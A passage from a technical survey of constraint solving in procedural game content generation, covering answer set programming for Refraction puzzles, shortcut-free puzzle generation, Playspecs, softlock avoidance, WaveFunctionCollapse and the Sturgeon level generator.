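| Extra Lua code in the ASP tool | 38 lines | none | 61 lines |
| Java, search time | under 1 ms | 650 ms | no solution within an hour |
| ASP, search time | under 1 ms | 110 ms | 350 ms |
| ASP, grounding and other preparation | 530 ms | 630 ms | 340 ms |

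Code in Lua, an ordinary scripting language, handled the arithmetic with fractions. The times are averages over 1,000 runs with different random seeds, all using inputs from one difficult late-game puzzle.

With preparation included, ASP was much slower than Java at generating missions and slightly slower at embedding them (740 ms against 650 ms). ASP can save the prepared program and reuse it while the requirements stay the same, and it then embeds missions about six times faster. The difference was decisive only in puzzle solving, where the ASP tool took 0.7 seconds in total and the Java search found nothing in an hour.

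The Java search was a reasonable baseline. Smith and colleagues had already improved it with a technique from their ASP tool, abandoning a search after a while and restarting it with different random choices. This made embedding up to ten thousand times faster on realistic puzzles. But the comparison covers only one puzzle, and the same people wrote both versions, turning to ASP after gaining experience with the Java tools. It shows that a general-purpose solver can beat a decent hand-written search on a hard problem, but not how often this happens.

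The Java mission tool sometimes produced networks that could not fit on any grid, such as those with three pieces connected in a triangle, because beams run only horizontally and vertically. The team had to discard these and try again. With ASP, they could also join the text of the mission and embedding programs into one puzzle generator, in which the solver chooses the network and the layout together.

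Rewriting the mission tool also exposed a gap in the old one. The Java pipeline always attached a target to any unused beam, so it never made a puzzle whose intended solution wastes a beam. This restriction was an unintended side effect of the procedure, and it made the design space smaller than the team had realised. The ASP version lets the designer require wasted beams, forbid them or leave them optional.

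### Every piece in one corner

When the team ran the ASP embedding tool with a fast, simple search strategy, it often packed all the pieces into a cluster near one corner of the grid. These puzzles met the specification because the pieces did not overlap, the beams connected them correctly and the player could solve the puzzle. But the team considered them unacceptable because they were ugly.

The Java tool had the same design space. Without style rules, both tools could produce every valid layout of a network, so the packed layouts had always been possible. The tools differed in which layouts came up. A solver guarantees that every result lies in the design space, but not which results it will find first, and a search that tries the lowest coordinates first could easily fill a corner.

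The obvious remedy was to make the search more random or to choose another strategy. The team tried both and found neither reliable. They decided to forbid the packed layouts outright, which meant writing down what a balanced layout is. Their definition divides the grid into a west and an east half, and also into a north and a south half. A half is active if a beam passes through at least one piece in it, and every half must be active. In the notation of the maze program, the rule for the west half might look like this:

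```
active(west) :- powered(P), at(P,X,Y), X <= 5.
:- not active(west).
```

Three more pairs of lines cover the other halves. The definition is crude, because one powered piece in the north-west corner and one in the south-east would make all four halves active, even if every other piece sat next to one of them. Still, it removed the failure the team had seen, and no random setting could guarantee that. The team then wrote rules for symmetrical obstacles, crossing beams and touching pieces, which let them ask for a tidy or a deliberately messy layout of the same network.

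Smith and Mateas argued that a designer generally develops a specification by starting with a loose description, looking at what the solver returns, and adding constraints to exclude whatever is wrong. They claimed that repeatedly ruling out undesirable regions of a design space is easier than guessing a procedure that avoids them all. Adam Smith's dissertation, *Mechanizing Exploratory Game Design*, calls these "iteratively discovered constraints". One of its examples is *Variations Forever*, a game that generates the rules of small arcade games. Some of the early games it generated required the player to escape from an area completely enclosed by a wall.

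In *ASP with applications to mazes and levels*, Nelson and Smith refine a dungeon generator by adding constraints over several rounds. The player has to carry a gem to an altar, which unlocks the exit. Their first program placed one gem, one altar and any number of walls, and produced scattered blocks that did not look like a dungeon. They then required walls over half the map, open space around the altar and a gem set into a larger wall. The maps now looked right, but in many of them the player could not get the gem to the altar. So they had the program generate a route with each map, and added a constraint that the route reach the gem, the altar and the exit in that order. This made every map solvable, but the gem and altar often lay almost on the way to the exit, so fetching the gem hardly mattered.

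Much of the appeal is that few lines are needed. Smith and Mateas noticed a dull run of magenta tiles in one of their coloured mazes. Three more lines would keep such runs off the shortest route while still allowing them elsewhere to mislead the player. They also suggest a way to handle qualities that nobody can define. A designer may not be able to say fully what makes a maze difficult, but can describe several ways a maze is too easy and forbid each of them.

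However, a designer can only forbid failures that turn up, and solvers are poor at producing a representative sample of the possible levels. Nelson's web version of the textbook programs, *ASP level generation examples from our PCG textbook*, warns that the first dungeon program will probably never display a map with walls, although the design space contains many such maps. Someone who looked only at the displayed maps would conclude that walls needed no rules. The page recommends generating many levels and choosing among them at random, or using a separate tool, xorro, that samples answer sets more evenly.

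### What the method costs

Grounding can take longer than the search, as it did for two of the three *Refraction* tools. The number of concrete cases depends on how many things a rule mentions. A six-by-six maze has 120 ways to step from one cell to a neighbour. A rule that also includes the time of each step needs a separate case for each step at each of up to 35 moments, or up to 4,200 cases. A 21-by-21 maze has about 12 times as many cells, but the same rule has up to 739,200 cases, 176 times as many. The *Refraction* programs grow with the cube of the number of pieces that the player controls, so twice as many pieces would mean about eight times as many cases. The team called this growth a "theoretical curiosity", which is fair because the game never gives the player more than a handful of pieces.

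The search can also become slow as levels grow. Smith and Mateas rebuilt an evolutionary generator for chromatic mazes, in which the player may step only between tiles of the same colour or of neighbouring colours on a colour wheel. For a six-by-six grid, they could make and draw a maze with a solution of 20 to 35 steps in a quarter of a second, and 10,000 different mazes in one second. Finding one with a 35-step solution, the longest possible, took 2.5 seconds. On a 21-by-21 grid, they asked for progressively longer solutions and reached only 114 steps after two hours. The original evolutionary algorithm had found a maze with a 292-step solution, though its author did not report how long it took.

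That last task was unusually hard because it required the best maze, not just a good one. Optimisation is also hard in an example on Nelson's web page, where a program that minimises vertical passages works on a five-by-five maze but becomes impractically slow on much larger ones. Smith and Mateas recommend setting a threshold, such as at least 22 steps, and accepting any result that meets it. In the worst case, a solver's running time still grows exponentially with the size of the grounded program. In their experience, most game content is far from the worst case because it has many valid results and the solver needs to find only a few.

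Another way to handle large levels is to divide them. Smith and Bryson, in *A Logical Approach to Building Dungeons*, wanted dungeons of 60 by 60 tiles, a hundred times the size of the small chromatic maze, and expected that solving for every tile would take far longer than two hours. They split the map into 36 regions of 10 by 10 tiles and had the solver choose only a type of room or corridor for each region, so that neighbouring openings matched and the player could cross the dungeon. The solver found one plan in 6.1 seconds and a hundred plans in 6.24, so it spent nearly all the time on work it had to do only once. A later step fills in the tiles. Dividing the map makes the generator incomplete, because it will never produce a dungeon with a room that straddles two regions.

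Someone also has to write the rules of the game in logic. For a maze this takes three lines. Nelson and Smith point out that only the rules that affect the content are needed, but these can still be intricate, and programmers simplify them. *Graph-based Generation of Action-Adventure Dungeon Levels using Answer Set Programming* (Smith, Padget and Vidler, 2018) describes a generator for dungeons with locks and keys in the style of *Zelda*. In the original games a small key opens any small lock, so a player can use a key on the wrong door and get stuck. In the generated dungeons each key fits one particular lock and there are no loops, which prevents this problem but also removes some of the player's choices. A proof that such a dungeon is solvable would not apply to a game with interchangeable keys.

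When some requirements do not suit ASP, a solver can do part of the job. Diorama uses ASP to place cliffs, bases and oil wells, where a mistake would spoil the match, and ordinary code to smooth the terrain and draw roads. The guarantee still holds because the later steps cannot block a route that the solver relied on. Tanagra, a tool in which a designer and a program build platform levels together, uses a numerical constraint solver inside a larger generate-and-test loop to keep every platform within reach.

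### Is ordinary logic enough?

Ian Horswill, who makes constraint tools for games, accepts the general approach but doubts that ASP is usually the right language for it. In *Answer Set Programming for PCG*, Horswill (2021) gives an example in which a character may be ebullient or depressive but not both, and all tanners are depressive. In classical logic, these two statements allow four kinds of character: one with no traits, one who is only ebullient, one who is only depressive, and a depressive tanner. Translated line by line into ASP, they allow only the character with no traits, because ASP treats everything as false unless a rule gives a reason for it, and the translation lacks the choice rules that would let a character be ebullient or a tanner.

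Horswill concedes that an experienced programmer would not make this mistake, but the example points to a deeper difficulty. In classical logic, adding a statement can only remove results. If an expected result is missing, at least one statement contradicts it, and the programmer can look for that statement. In ASP, adding a rule can remove results, add them or do both, so a problem may not come from any single line. Horswill and three doctoral students once spent twenty minutes on a 12-line program that had no answer sets, and they never found out why. This is an anecdote, but it matters because the method's main selling point is that designers can add a line, look at the results and add another.

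Horswill agrees that some problems need what ASP offers, and the maze is one of them. If the reachability rules were treated as classical implications, a solver would have to mark every cell that the player can reach, but it could also mark others. It could mark the exit as reachable in any grid, so every grid would pass. Changing "if" to "if and only if" would not be enough. The exit could then count as reachable because f is reachable, and f because the exit is. Of the 128 grids with an open start and exit, 96 would pass, including 45 with no path. ASP rules out such circular reasoning, because a fact belongs to an answer set only if a chain of rules leads to it from the given facts and the guesses.

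Classical logic can express the same requirement for a grid of fixed size, but the number of statements grows with the cube of the number of cells, reaching tens of billions for a 60-by-60 dungeon. Horswill recommends an ordinary logic solver for character traits, items and relationships, which rarely involve chains of this kind. Horswill wrote one such solver, CatSAT, which generates characters in the commercial game *City of Gangsters*. For levels, Horswill would like a language that behaves like classical logic except for one special operator for reachability.

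## Requirements on every possible way of playing, from 2013

One solution proves that a player can finish a level, but it does not show how else a player might finish it. This matters in a game like *Refraction*, where a player who finds another solution may never practise the fractions the level is meant to teach.

In *Quantifying over Play*, Smith and colleagues describe a level that one of the game's designers made with a learning scientist. The player was meant to produce 2/12 by adding 1/12 and 1/12. Some learners add the denominators as well as the numerators and think that 1/6 + 1/6 makes 2/12, so the designer put two 1/6 sources on the board to catch this mistake. Much later, the team realised that 2/12 equals 1/6, so a player could send one of the 1/6 beams straight to the target and finish without adding anything.

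Such a solution is a shortcut, which means it completes the level in a way the designer did not want to be possible. Some shortcuts in *Refraction* leave most of the benders off the board, but others use more pieces than the intended solution and still never form the required sum. Adding decoy pieces or obstacles may not help, because extra decoys often give the player the parts for a simpler solution, and extra obstacles can make the beams' paths so obvious that the player solves the puzzle without thinking about fractions.

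Other games have the same problem. *Snowman Editor* calls unplanned solutions a common problem in level design and proposes using a planning program to find them in the puzzle game *A Good Snowman Is Hard To Build*. In a text adventure, a player may find a route that skips scenes essential to the plot.

Designers usually rely on careful thought, playtesting and obvious checkpoints to prevent shortcuts, but sometimes still release levels that have them. The *Refraction* team had already made at least eight sequences of 20 to 50 levels, and the planned sequel, *Refraction 2*, would adapt to each player and need many more. The team's earlier ASP tools could generate a puzzle with an intended solution, or search a finished puzzle for a different one, but could not generate a puzzle in which every solution used the concept.

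### From one solution to all of them

Smith and colleagues state the problem in logical notation, where ∃ means "there is", ∀ "for every", ∧ "and", and ⇒ "implies". Here p is a puzzle, s is the intended solution, and t is anything a player might try. Form(p) means the puzzle has the right layout, Solves(t, p) means t solves it, and Concept(t, p) means t uses what the designer wants to teach.

In the nine-cell maze, a layout counts as right if its start and exit are open, and the concept is passing through the centre.

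| Requirement | Formula | Mazes that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The layout is right | ∃p Form(p) | 128 |
| The maze is also solvable | ∃p, s [Form(p) ∧ Solves(s, p)] | 51 |
| A given maze has no shortcut | ∀t [Solves(t, p) ⇒ Concept(t, p)] | 98 |
| The maze is solvable and has no shortcut | ∃p, s ∀t (Solves(s, p) ∧ [Solves(t, p) ⇒ Concept(t, p)]) | 21 |

The 98 mazes without a shortcut include all 77 that have no path, because a maze with no solution can't have an unwanted one. A designer who only ruled out shortcuts would therefore get mostly unsolvable mazes, so the last formula also requires a solution.

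Of the 51 solvable mazes, 36 have an open centre and at least one route through it. In 15 of these, the player can also go around the centre, because a, b and d are all open, or c, e and f are. In the other 21, every route passes through the centre.

An ordinary ASP constraint can easily produce the 36 mazes when the designer wants only the 21. Suppose the program guesses a route along with the maze and marks the route's cells with `route`. The constraint `:- not route(2,2).` then rejects every result whose guessed route misses the centre. But the solver may guess a route through the centre even where the player could walk around it, so all 36 mazes remain.

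Nelson and Smith explain this with their gem-and-altar dungeon, which they wanted to make the player explore. They required every solution to touch at least ten tiles before the player picks up the gem, ten more on the way to the altar and ten more on the way out. Constraining only the guessed route would produce dungeons where the player can wander but doesn't need to. With the requirement on every solution, the solver produced hidden rooms off the main path, although no rule mentioned rooms.

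### Why the stronger requirement is harder

A problem is in the class NP if a program can check a proposed answer quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the answer may take far longer. Generating a puzzle with a certain layout is in NP if the layout is quick to check. Generating a solvable puzzle is also in NP if solutions are quick to check, because the answer can include both the puzzle and its solution. In *Refraction*, the program checks a solution by following the beams through the pieces.

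Some games do not meet this condition. Aloupis, Demaine and colleagues (2015), in *Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard*, proved that generalised versions of the *Donkey Kong Country* games and several *Zelda* games are PSPACE-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. Unless PSPACE turns out to equal NP, some solvable levels in these games have no proof of solvability that a program could check quickly. A generator can avoid this difficulty by limiting the number of moves.

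Deciding whether a puzzle is free of shortcuts is in coNP, the class of problems where a "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. Here, a single shortcut proves that the answer is "no". To prove that the puzzle has no shortcuts, the program has to rule out every arrangement of the pieces, and there are about 860 billion ways to place just six different pieces on an empty ten-by-ten board.

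Generating a solvable puzzle without shortcuts belongs to the class "NP with an NP oracle", where an oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. To check a puzzle and its intended solution, a program must also find out whether a shortcut exists, which is itself an NP question. With the oracle, the check would be quick. Smith and colleagues show that the general problem is as hard as any in this class. Most computer scientists assume that the class is larger than NP, in which case ordinary ASP cannot express all such problems without enormous programs.

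The maze is much easier than the general problem. To find out whether any route avoids the centre, a program can treat the centre as a wall and mark cells outward from the start again. Adding these lines to the earlier maze program leaves exactly the 21 mazes:

```
centre(2,2).
bypass(X,Y) :- start(X,Y), open(X,Y).
bypass(X+DX,Y+DY) :- bypass(X,Y), step(DX,DY),
                     open(X+DX,Y+DY),
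                     not centre(X+DX,Y+DY).
:- finish(X,Y), bypass(X,Y).
```

The program deduces every cell the player can reach without using the centre, so it covers all the routes without listing them. *ASP level generation examples from our PCG textbook* gives a minimum path length as an example of something basic ASP cannot directly require. That is true of its dungeon program, which guesses a route, but Smith's maze tutorial set a minimum by deducing which cells the player could reach at each step. In *Refraction*, a piece the player uses in one place is unavailable elsewhere, so marking squares one at a time would not cover all the arrangements.

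### A generator and a tester that share what they learn

Smith and colleagues rejected a simple pipeline in which one tool would generate solvable puzzles and another would search each puzzle for shortcuts and discard it if it had any. The first tool would get no information about why its puzzles failed, so it could keep generating variations with the same flaw. If no puzzle could enforce the concept, the pipeline would have to go through every solvable puzzle to establish that.

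They used a solver designed for this class of problems, from *Conflict-Driven Disjunctive Answer Set Solving* (Drescher, Gebser and colleagues, 2008). It combines two searches: a generator proposes a complete candidate, and a tester looks for a counterexample, which in this case is a shortcut. If the tester finds none, the solver outputs the candidate. Otherwise, the solver identifies which of the generator's choices made the shortcut possible, records that combination as a nogood and goes back to change one of those choices.

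Suppose the generator proposes the maze in which every cell is open. The tester finds the route through a, b and d, which avoids the centre. A pipeline would discard only this maze, but the paired solver can record that a, b and d must not all be open, which excludes 16 mazes at once. A second counterexample, through c, e and f, raises the total to 30. Every solvable maze that remains is one of the 21, so two counterexamples are enough. In the worst case, a pipeline would discard the 30 mazes one by one.

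The pairing helps even more when the request is impossible. If the designer insists that c, e and f stay open, all 16 remaining mazes have a shortcut. The pipeline has to test all 16 to find this out, but the paired solver needs only one counterexample.

Real counterexamples may be less informative. *Harnessing Incremental Answer Set Solving for Reasoning in Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2021) describes a similar loop for a problem in formal argumentation. Each counterexample excludes at least the candidate it refutes, and how many others it excludes depends on how precisely the solver can identify why the candidate failed. The tester can also learn from earlier rounds. In *Advanced Conflict-Driven Disjunctive Answer Set Solving*, Gebser, Kaufmann and Schaub point out that existing solvers kept restarting the tester and so repeated much of its work. Their solver starts both searches once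 and lets each keep what it has learned.

Writing programs for these solvers directly is difficult even for people who know ASP. Smith and colleagues therefore wrote a seven-line program that, together with an existing library, translates an ordinary ASP program into the required form. The designer only has to mark what belongs to the puzzle and what counts as the concept. For a maze program that guesses a route, this takes two lines:

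```
__level_design(open(X,Y)) :- open(X,Y).
__concept :- route(2,2).
```

The first line keeps the open cells fixed while the tester looks for another route. The second defines the concept that every route must satisfy. The translation relies on older software and does not run directly on the current web solver, so the textbook's web page leaves out its shortcut example. A newer extension of ASP lets programmers write "there is" and "for every" directly. Cuteri, Mazzotta and Ricca (2026), in *2-ASP(Q) programs with weak constraints*, solve such programs with CASPER, which also learns from counterexamples.

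### Four puzzles for *Refraction 2*

Smith and colleagues described the game in about 120 lines of ASP and generated puzzles with about 40 pieces, including sources, targets and obstacles. They ran the solver on a 2011 laptop.

| What every solution had to do | Total time | Search alone |
|---|---|---|
| Use at least one splitter and one combiner | 7.26 s | 2.12 s |
| Use at least two splitters and two combiners | 18.9 s | 8.29 s |
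| Connect three sources and three targets in a single network that uses every piece | 152 s | 140 s |
| The same, on a board without obstacles | 74.2 s | 67.2 s |

Judging by its sources and targets, the puzzle with two splitters and two combiners seems to need no arithmetic. The difficulty comes from the directions in which the pieces send the beams. The player has to turn the given beams into beams of power 1 and 4, then recombine these into beams of power 2 and 3 that point the right way.

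The team made the single-network requirement unrealistically strict to test the solver. A human designer might surround the pieces with obstacles until there were few enough solutions to check by hand. The puzzle without obstacles has many solutions, and they all use the whole network.

Each reported time is for finding one puzzle, so the figures do not show how much the times vary. Smith and colleagues did not time a pipeline on the same tasks, and their argument against it relies on the reasoning above. The results show that the method was practical for preparing levels in advance, but a player would probably not wait two and a half minutes for the next level.

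### Checking solutions with Playspecs

To use this method for another game, a programmer has to write its rules in ASP. *Playspecs* (Osborn, Samuel and colleagues, 2015) offers designers a way to state requirements on play without doing that. A Playspec is a pattern that matches sequences of game states, much as a search pattern matches text. For the maze, the rule might be `..., centre, ...`, where `...` stands for any number of states and `centre` for a state with the player in the centre.

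Osborn and colleagues added Playspecs to PuzzleScript, an engine for grid-based puzzle games. A designer can require the player to flip the red, green and blue switches in that order, or to push a box off its goal and put it back later. A program then uses the game's own engine to search for solutions to the level, and shows the designer the exact moves of any that break the rule. From these moves, the designer may also discover that the rule itself is wrong.

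This approach takes much less work, but it gives a weaker result because the program checks only the solutions it finds, and finding all of them can take a very long time. Osborn and colleagues say the approach helps designers "build confidence" that a level has no shortcuts. They note that the same patterns could be used in a proof if somebody wrote a formal model of the game. Designers can also apply the patterns to recordings of real players, as the team began doing with the social simulation *Prom Week*.

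Many recent systems still check only that a solution exists. The constraint solvers behind *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (2025) supply one solution for each solvable level, and the paper notes that there may be many others. *ScriptDoctor* (2025), in which a language model writes whole PuzzleScript games, accepts a game if it compiles and each level has a solution of more than ten moves. Its breadth-first search finds the shortest solutions first, so the test can rule out levels with any solution of ten moves or fewer, but it does not require the player to use any particular idea.

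### Places the player cannot leave

A level can also trap players who leave the intended route without finding another. In *Stuck in the Middle*, Cooper and Bazzaz (2025) generate levels without softlocks, situations where the player has not lost but can no longer reach the goal. The one-way drop in the item randomizer can cause a softlock.

Their program marks every place the player can reach from the start, every place from which the player can reach the goal, and places from which the player is certain to lose, such as a pit. From every place the player can reach, the player must either be able to reach the goal or be certain to lose. Losing is acceptable because the game then ends and the player can start again. The nine-cell maze always meets the requirement because the player can walk back from anywhere.

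This requirement also covers everything the player might do, but it concerns individual places on a grid, which an ordinary solver can mark one by one. Cooper and Bazzaz generated 50 levels for each of three games and compared the times with those for levels that only needed a path to the goal. The median time rose from 0.17 to 0.53 seconds in a digging game, from 0.18 to 1.38 seconds in a game about sliding on ice, and from 1.59 to 7.36 seconds in a version of *Super Mario*. They considered only movement, so their method would not yet handle the randomizer's keys and tools.

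### Unknown moves and indescribable shortcuts

A proof that no shortcut exists needs a more complete description of the game than a proof that a level is solvable. If the programmer forgets a legal move, any solution the solver finds still works, since the player does not have to use the extra move. But the forgotten move may be a shortcut. Suppose the maze program allows only straight steps and the real game also allows diagonal ones. All 51 solvable mazes stay solvable. But of the 21 in which every route had to cross the centre, 13 now have a way around it, such as stepping diagonally from a to d. A claim about every input to a language model has the same logical form, but language models have no comparably short list of legal moves.

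The board also has to be finite, and in practice fairly small, because the solver needs a fixed set of pieces and positions to search. Cooper and Bazzaz likewise fix in advance how many rounds of marking the solver may use, and reject any level if the last round still marks a new place. Their result is reliable for the levels they accept, but they may reject a level with very long routes because it needs more rounds than they allow.

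Finally, the solver excludes only shortcuts that somebody has described. Smith and colleagues hoped to define some of these shortcuts using models of how real players behave, because a list of required pieces is a poor guide to what a player finds interesting. Even if every solution includes 1/12 + 1/12, a player may find one by moving pieces around until the target lights up. *PuzzleJAX* (2025) reports a related worry from PuzzleScript's creator, who is reluctant to build a solver into the editor because designers might start making puzzles that are hard for a search program but no fun for people.

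## Constraints learned from example levels, 2016 to 2026

A solver needs every requirement stated explicitly, and the look of a level is hard to put into rules. The *Refraction* team had to define balance to keep the pieces from crowding into one corner. In September 2016 the game developer Maxim Gumin released WaveFunctionCollapse (WFC), a program that learns from an example instead. It reads a small picture or level and produces larger ones in the same style by making sure that every small window of the output also occurs in the example. The name loosely refers to quantum mechanics, because each part of the output starts with all its possible contents, which the program gradually narrows to one.

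Karth and Smith (2017), in *WaveFunctionCollapse is Constraint Solving in the Wild*, explain the algorithm from its source code:

1. Cut the example into overlapping windows, often three cells by three, and list the different patterns and how often each occurs.
2. Record which patterns can lie next to each other, one cell apart, without disagreeing about the cells they share.
3. Start with an output in which every window could still hold any pattern.
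4. Find the window with the fewest options left and pick one of them at random, favouring patterns that are common in the example. (Gumin's measure of "fewest", entropy, also takes these frequencies into account.)
5. Remove every pattern that no longer fits from the neighbouring windows, then from their neighbours, until nothing more changes. This is called constraint propagation.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until every window has exactly one pattern. If a window has none left, which is a contradiction, discard everything and start again.

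The nine-cell maze shows what can go wrong even without a contradiction. Suppose the example is the maze on the left, where `#` is a wall, and the windows are two-by-two cells.

```
Example        Result 1       Result 2
S # .          S # .          S # .
. # .          . # .          . # .
. . E          . . E          . # E
```

The example contains four windows, all different:

```
 A        B        C        D
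. #      # .      . #      # .
. #      # .      . .      . .
```

The program now has to fill a new three-by-three maze with an open start. The top-left window must be A or C, since the other two begin with a wall. Nothing fits below C, because no pattern has two open cells at the top, so the window must be A. Only B fits to the right of A. The lower-left window can still be A or C, and the program picks one with equal probability. If it picks C, D has to follow, and the maze copies the example. If it picks A, B has to follow, and the wall runs all the way down. Every window in that second maze occurs in the example, but the player cannot reach the exit.

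Larger windows would prevent this failure, but with three-by-three windows the program could only copy the example. In a bigger level, a wall longer than the window could still close off the exit. Whether a path exists is a global property, which depends on the whole level, while WFC enforces only local properties.

Some games need little more than local properties. *Proc Skater 2016*, the first game to use WFC for its levels, builds skate parks from ready-made pieces, and matching each piece to its neighbours keeps the surfaces smooth enough to skate on. The roguelike *Caves of Qud* needs connected maps, so its developers add doorways and connections after WFC has finished. Bhaumik, Togelius and colleagues (2026) also mention *Bad North* and *Townscaper* in *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators*. Martin O'Leary adapted the algorithm to poetry, using sequences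 of syllables as tiles and adding long-distance constraints for rhyme and metre. The constraints for limericks were much harder to satisfy than those for sonnets.

### WFC in two rules

Karth and Smith argue that WFC is a constraint solver, although many artists who use it have never written a constraint. It uses two standard solving techniques, propagation and choosing the most constrained position first. Most solvers backtrack when they reach a dead end, undoing a recent choice, but Gumin's program starts over.

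They rewrote the task in answer set programming, using two rules. In slightly different notation, these are:

```
{ at(X,Y,P) : pattern(P) } = 1 :- window(X,Y).
:- at(X,Y,P), at(X+DX,Y+DY,Q), step(DX,DY),
   not fits(P,Q,DX,DY).
```

The first rule gives every window exactly one pattern, and the second forbids neighbours that do not fit. Karth and Smith generated ten images of 48 by 48 cells from each of three of Gumin's examples, and the solver never had to undo a choice. It made only about 325 to 435 choices to fill the 2,304 positions in each image, because propagation determined the rest. This was still true when the solver filled the grid in reading order, so Gumin's rule for choosing the next window mattered less than propagation. But when the solver picked positions at random, it always reached the one-minute time limit after thousands of dead ends, because it filled distant areas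 that later failed to join up.

They then added one global requirement, that every pattern in the example must appear somewhere in the output:

```
:- pattern(P), not at(_,_,P).
```

This made little difference for two of the examples. For the third, a city skyline, it led to hundreds of dead ends. A solver that restarted after each dead end, as WFC does, found no image within a minute, while a solver that could backtrack soon found one. Restarting works well when dead ends are rare, but it discards all the correct choices along with the wrong one. Karth and Smith expected games to need more global requirements, such as a path to every place the player might occupy.

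Nearly a decade later, this remains the main limitation of WFC. *Evolutionary Wave Function Collapse* (2026) describes an attempt to overcome it with an evolutionary algorithm, and reports that this works well when the desired property emerges from local structure. In levels modelled on *Zelda*, the algorithm improved the arrangement of the parts but still struggled with global requirements. The paper suggests adding explicit constraint solving for requirements such as unique items and the order of keys and doors.

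### A path to the exit

Seth Cooper's level generator Sturgeon combines learned patterns with requirements from the designer. Cooper (2022), in *Sturgeon*, uses four kinds of rule:

| Rule | Source | Strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell has exactly one tile | Built in | Hard constraint |
| Neighbouring tiles follow known patterns | Example level | Usually a hard constraint |
| Tile counts stay within 50% of the target | Example level | Preference |
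| A path leads from start to goal | Designer's description of movement | Hard constraint |

The designer has to describe each possible move and the cells it needs, because the program does not learn how the player moves. A jump, for example, requires solid ground under the take-off point and open cells along the arc. In the tiny maze above, the path rule would leave only the version with the gap.

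To guarantee a path, Sturgeon has the solver select a set of moves. Each cell may have at most one selected move into it and at most one out of it. The goal must have a move into it and none out of it, and every other cell on a path, except the start, must have a move into it. We can therefore trace the moves backwards from the goal. The trace cannot loop, because a cell would then have two moves out of it or the goal would have one, so it must end at the start.

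This encoding avoids the circular reasoning that makes reachability awkward to express in ordinary logic. It also needs only a few statements for each possible move, because it describes one path instead of marking every cell the player can reach. The solver may also select closed loops elsewhere, but they don't affect the path. The path can be very roundabout, and some cave levels contain areas that the player can never enter.

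Sturgeon can also imitate WFC while controlling properties of the whole picture. Cooper used it to generate versions of one of Gumin's images with exactly one flower and with exactly seven. The median time was 30.3 seconds for one flower and 3.6 seconds for seven.

### A playthrough with every level

A path is not enough in a game where the player pushes boxes or picks up keys, because the level changes during play. Cooper (2023), in *Sturgeon-MKIII*, therefore has the solver produce the level together with a complete example playthrough. The designer writes the game's rules as replacements of tiles. If `@` is the player, `-` an empty cell and `#` a box, two rules might be:

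```
@ -     becomes   - @      (walk)
@ # -   becomes   - @ #    (push a box)
```

The solver works with a separate copy of the level for every moment of play. The first copy must meet the design rules, and the last must show a completed level. Each copy can differ from the previous one only through changes that the replacement rules allow. A solution to this single problem contains both the level and a sequence of moves that completes it.

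For nine small applications, the median time to generate a level and its playthrough ranged from 3 to 116 seconds. Box-pushing puzzles on an eight-by-eight grid took 4 seconds, and the slowest single run took more than seven minutes. In *Sturgeon-MKIV*, Cooper and Bazzaz later extended the method from grids to networks of connected places.

The playthrough is strong evidence, but only about the game that the replacement rules describe. *Representing and Generating Levels Over Time through Playtrace Reconstructive Partitioning* (2026) points out that somebody has to write these rules by hand. Vandara, Facey and Cooper, in *Spacetime Level Generation and Editing with Constraints from Examples*, reduce this work by learning constraints from examples that contain a level and its solution. When enemies can move in several ways, one playthrough shows only that the player can win against one sequence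 of enemy moves.

Continuous movement creates another difficulty. *Spacetime Constraints for Continuous Gameplay* (Vandara and Cooper, 2026) applies the approach to a platform game in which the character has a position, velocity and acceleration. The levels had 106 moments of play and at most five blocks, two hazards and one goal. Generating a level with its path took 198 seconds on average, and some paths slipped through or around parts of the level. Vandara and Cooper think the likely causes are the gaps between moments and the solver's very precise control of the character. Such a path may satisfy every equation without being evidence that a person can finish the level. They suggest that a solver could help designers find these flaws.

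### Asking for unusual levels

Designers often study a generator's expressive range by producing many levels and plotting them by two measures. An empty area of the plot may mean that the generator cannot make such levels, or only that it rarely does. In *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2025) reversed the process by choosing a point on the plot and using Sturgeon to generate a level there.

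They used pieces of *Super Mario* levels, 20 tiles wide and 14 high. One measure, density, was the number of tiles that were not background, and the other, difficulty, was the number of enemies and hazards, including gaps. Both are tile counts, which Sturgeon can fix exactly. Bazzaz and Cooper compared three ways of learning patterns, from strict to loose, allowing each up to 12 hours in total and 15 minutes per attempt:

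| Strictness of patterns | Attempts | Levels found | Failed | Timed out | Mean time per level found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 177 | 2 | 21 | 150 s |
| Medium | 294 | 282 | 2 | 10 | 8.4 s |
| Loose | 315 | 313 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 s |

A failed attempt proves that no level with those counts fits the patterns, but a timeout doesn't show whether one exists. Loose patterns filled the plot fastest but allowed odder structures, such as pipes at unusual positions and heights. Without target counts, it was also hard to use them to produce levels that were both playable and interesting.

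### One tile can change the answer

The solver's ability to enforce global rules matters because a small local change can break them. For *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus*, Bazzaz and Cooper used Sturgeon to generate tens of thousands of levels for four simple games. They then replaced single tiles in 100 levels per game and recorded how often this changed whether the level was solvable. They also recorded how often it changed whether the level was acceptable, meaning free of broken local structures such as incomplete pipes.

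| Single-tile changes that altered | Cave | Platform | Crates | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvability | 43.1% | 17.1% | 78.9% | 17.5% |
| Local acceptability | 43.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 42.5% |

In Crates, a box-pushing game, no change broke a local rule, yet nearly four in five changed whether the player could finish. A checker limited to local patterns would have missed all of these. The share is probably so high partly because one replacement can add a crate without a slot or remove a slot that a crate needs. In Vertical, a climbing game, a wrong tile more often spoiled the appearance without blocking the player, because many of the game's tiles look different but work the same way.

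### Lode Runner without digging

Sturgeon makes both the patterns and the path compulsory. Bhaumik and colleagues kept only the patterns compulsory and used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to make levels playable. They tested this on *Lode Runner*, a 1983 game in which the player collects gold while avoiding enemies. The player cannot jump but can walk, climb ladders, cross ropes, and dig holes in brick floors to open a route or trap an enemy.

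Their generator follows the steps of WFC, but a neural network chooses the next pattern where WFC would use a weighted random draw. The program blocks every pattern that WFC has ruled out, much as constrained decoding blocks tokens in a language model. The network gets a reward when more gold becomes reachable and a penalty when less does. The reward function also favors including at least four pieces of gold, and it subtracts 20 points if the network's choice leads to a contradiction, which ends the attempt.

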